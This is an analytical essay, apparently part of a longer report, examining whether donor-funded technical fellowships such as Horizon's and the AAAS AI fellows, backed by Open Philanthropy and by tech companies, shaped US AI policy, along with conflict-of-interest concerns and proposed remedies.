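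Nobody seems to dispute these placements. Politico also inferred that the fellows belonged to a "powerful influence network" pushing Washington towards long-term risks, and cited critics who feared this would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is hard to accept because Open Philanthropy had published its first fellows' names and hosts. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, wrote that the fellows were working to shift policy towards existential risk, implying that this was their assignment. Neither account identifies a bill, letter or hearing that a fellow changed in that direction.

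The suspicion about the funders' financial interests rests on Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and on several connections between Moskovitz and Anthropic. These ties are real, but they don't show what the fellows did for either company.

### "Sufficient alignment"

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". He said Horizon's founders ran the programme as consultants until they had their own legal entity. Remco Zwetsloot has also said that he ran it independently.

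The 2021 call for applications makes this reply look incomplete. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship aimed to "help grow the community of people" working where American policy overlapped with its own longtermist work. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-term future should be a leading moral priority. Selectors would look mainly for "sufficient alignment" with Open Philanthropy's longtermist interests and priorities, suitability for policy work, and some expertise or experience relevant to emerging technology.

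Applicants also had to write a statement on how their interests and plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals for technology's effects on society. According to the Technology Policy Fellowship account that answered applicants' questions online, they were also asked to name a specific policy that the government should pursue on AI, biosecurity or a similar technology. The selectors therefore had each applicant's policy views in writing.

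The standard for expertise was much looser. Open Philanthropy invited "technical and non-technical people" and explained that it took less to count as having "technology expertise" in Washington than in San Francisco. Someone from a health technology company could usually present that experience as relevant without having built a machine learning system. For junior fellows, a few classes or a term paper might be enough, though they still had to explain how their plans suited the funder.

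Levine's statement may be literally true, since Zwetsloot's team could have done all the screening. But a funder whose priorities are among the selection criteria can influence who is chosen without reading the applications. Open Philanthropy also called the people chosen "our fellows" when it announced them.

In its favour, Open Philanthropy was open about its criteria, and many charities prefer recruits who care about their cause. The first class was also more varied than the criteria might suggest. According to the biographies Open Philanthropy published, Michael Yang had studied algorithmic fairness and went to work on equity in government technology. Krystal Jackson had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau and organised for Data for Black Lives. Three others had worked at research centres concerned with existential or long-term risk. The biographies don't record opinions, so they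 don't show how far the 15 agreed with the funder.

The call is also evidence about only one class of fellows. Horizon, which now chooses the fellows, says it doesn't screen for ideological alignment. If so, it dropped the most troubling criterion when it became independent. Politico's total included current and former fellows, so it probably includes people chosen under both sets of rules.

### Export controls and a senator's bill

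The complaint had changed by 2025, when the Washington Examiner argued that Horizon's fellows had worked on policies that effective altruists favour, especially limits on selling advanced chips to China. It relied partly on two profiles that Horizon had published. One fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, had researched whether such controls could reduce risks from combining AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

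The Examiner then turned to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. While hosting the fellow, Banks's office had also drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act, but it did not respond.

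The article documents export-control work by two fellows and a coincidence of timing in Banks's office, but it doesn't show that a fellow gave Banks the idea. National security hawks also support chip controls, and a Republican senator could easily have reached that position without a fellow's help. The suspicion of a financial motive also looks weaker here, since controls like these reduce the chip industry's sales.

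Career advisers could cite the data scientist's placement as a success, because they want technically trained people at the agency that wrote the flawed chip rule and a fellowship put one there. Critics can cite the same placement as proof that a donor's network has reached the regulator. Choosing between these readings would require knowing what the data scientist recommended and whether the analysis was sound.

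### Who directs a fellow

Horizon's main defence is that the host directs a fellow's work, as stated in its 2026 call, which was reposted on the job site PCDN. The examples Zwetsloot gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy hardly suggest a campaign about existential risk: auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and biotechnology research in Russia.

Supervision protects well against a fellow who openly pursues a private agenda, but less well when the office took the fellow because nobody else there understood the subject. A chief of staff can refuse to send a letter, but may not know whether "this is the most dangerous kind of model" is a technical finding or one side of an argument among experts.

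Fellows also decide which hosts to pursue, according to Binghamton University's copy of the 2027 call. A fellow who cares about export controls can approach a committee that handles them, and the committee can pick an applicant who agrees with it. The fellow may then spend a year advancing that shared view without anyone at Horizon or its donors telling them to.

Horizon refuses money meant to secure particular policy outcomes, but this rule has a similar limit. A donor who simply wants more people in government to take AI risk seriously can still give. Horizon can also favour certain subjects while staying neutral between policies, and its focus on AI and biotechnology follows its first funder's view of what deserves attention. Every specialist fellowship has to choose a subject, but the choice still affects what offices hear about.

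Horizon adds that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. This balance is striking because the programme has roots in effective altruism, and about 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey of that movement leaned left (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

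But party affiliation is a poor test of this charge, because people in both parties worry about AI. Fifteen fellows could split almost evenly between the parties and still agree about chip policy and catastrophic risk. A source close to Horizon made a more relevant claim, telling the Examiner that the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. The source is anonymous and friendly to Horizon, but some fellows have also published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing burdensome regulation. So at least some of the people Horizon chose did not share its first funder's outlook.

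### Fellows paid for by AI companies

The conflict of interest is easier to see when AI companies help to pay. In 2023 AAAS recruited six AI fellows for the Senate unusually quickly, giving candidates two weeks to apply and two more to leave their jobs and move to Washington. More than 130 people applied, according to the trade publication Knowledgespeak. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a law firm notice, lists the hosts as the Senate Banking Committee and Senators Cassidy, Kelly, Wyden, Heinrich and Rounds.

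In December 2023 Politico reported on the five technology companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, that were helping to fund the group. AAAS said the companies together provided about 35% of the programme's budget, with the rest coming from foundations, non-profits and individuals, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Two of the five, Google and OpenAI, had never before funded an AAAS technology programme.

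Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, suggested the idea to the head of AAAS over dinner in July, and within weeks AAAS had decided to send six experts. Mundie called it a personal initiative, said that no company he worked for had discussed it beforehand, and gave a small sum himself. He did tell some "friends", who decided for themselves whether to contribute.

AAAS replied that the companies could not influence whom it hired or where the fellows went, though it acknowledged that the mix of funders was unusual. The companies said they wanted to help Congress understand and regulate the technology. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in having staff work on laws that could benefit the companies funding them.

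Stretton's objection applies even if every fellow behaves well. An honest adviser may hesitate to recommend a rule that would hurt a sponsor, and colleagues can't easily see that hesitation. But Asia Business Daily doesn't report a case in which a fellow softened a rule or passed information to a company. Politico documented who paid and how the programme began, but it didn't establish an effect on legislation, which remains a reasonable worry.

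Five of the six had doctorates in AI. By that measure they were much closer to the expert the advisers describe than most of Horizon's first class. A fellow can be competent whatever the funder's interests, and the companies with the most to gain from AI rules may well be good at finding the people best able to explain those rules.

### Free, knowledgeable or like-minded

Suppose a senator already wants tighter chip controls, and a fellowship offers a hardware engineer who wants them too. The senator's office might accept because the engineer is free to employ, understands chips, or is an ally. The fellowship would count one more placement whichever the reason was.

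Making the office a few different offers would help show why it took the engineer, but nobody has tried this. If the office turned the engineer down when asked to pay half the salary, the free labour mattered most. If it would have been just as happy with a lawyer who favoured controls, it mainly wanted an ally. If it would pay for an engineer who opposed the controls, it surely valued the knowledge.

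The best clue is that in autumn 2023 two of the Senate offices, Heinrich's and Rounds's, each had a Horizon fellow and one of the AAAS fellows. They accepted help from a programme funded by people worried about AI and from another funded partly by people selling it, so they seem to have wanted free expert help more than one donor's outlook.

This ambiguity makes placement counts even weaker evidence that offices want technical training, but it doesn't weaken the advisers' case where experts can check the answer. Whether an A800 falls under a transfer-rate limit doesn't depend on who pays the engineer checking it, and a rival expert can repeat the check. A funder can much more easily influence a fellow's advice about which risks deserve a law, because no calculation can settle that question.

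### Since the investigations

Horizon's money now comes from more sources, but it has become harder to trace. In 2022 it was public knowledge that Open Philanthropy had paid for the first class. By 2024 the largest grants listed by Grantable came through the two intermediaries that need not name their donors. Smaller sums came from the Packard Foundation and from Giving What We Can, a charity started by two founders of effective altruism. The intermediaries' money may come from many unconnected people or from a few familiar donors. Horizon could settle this by publishing the names of its large donors, with their permission.

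The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism itself. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, called the movement's ideology dangerous. Forlini describes these attacks as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Mizell (2026) made a similar charge against Coefficient Giving in a Fox News report, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, citing critics who accused it of fuelling a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism".

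In 2023 critics feared that Moskovitz's money would spare AI companies from regulation, but now they complain that it leads to regulation. Both accusations could be partly true if the network favours strict rules on distant dangers and neglects present ones, but they can't both be right about the overall effect on the industry.

The slogans used against Horizon don't change who may legally pay its fellows. Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner both explain that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay fellows working in Congress or the executive branch, and Horizon was still recruiting on those terms in July 2026. The attacks could still make agencies wary of anyone with a Horizon fellowship on their CV, which would exclude good engineers along with partisan ones.

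### Paying from public funds

The most direct remedy is for Congress to pay its own experts. Congressional offices would still choose people for their views, but outside donors would no longer pick the candidates first.

A few offices may be moving that way. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting an AI fellow to his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027. No other House member appears to have hired anyone directly to work on AI alone (Irwin 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is*). Moran wants expertise in AI, policy research or national security, so the post may not go to a technically trained person.

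Publicly funded posts would cost more than the fellowships do now, but not much by Washington's standards. The base salary of a regular Horizon fellow in 2027 is $130,000. Before benefits, one expert at that salary for each of the 535 members of Congress would cost about $70 million a year, and one for each of the 100 senators would cost $13 million. By comparison, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to figures in Transformer, though not all of it concerned AI.

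The larger difficulty is that each office would have to find the money in a limited budget by giving up something else. Congressional officials cited this lack of money and staff in 2023 when they defended the company-funded fellows.

Interested parties also reach aides on public salaries. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in 2026 to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and the aides included staff for co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. If Congress banned outside fellowships without replacing them, offices would probably rely even more on companies for explanations.

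Stricter rules for fellowships would be cheaper. If other programmes had followed TechCongress' rules, the ban on money from technology companies would have stopped the five sponsors from funding the AAAS group, and the cap on any one funder's share would have ruled out Horizon's first class, which had a single main funder. Programmes could also publish their selection criteria and tell each host who paid for its fellow. A fellow could then stay off any bill in which a major funder has a direct financial stake. This would work when the funder is Nvidia and the bill regulates chips, but it would be almost useless for a donor concerned with the future of humanity, since nearly every AI bill touches on that.
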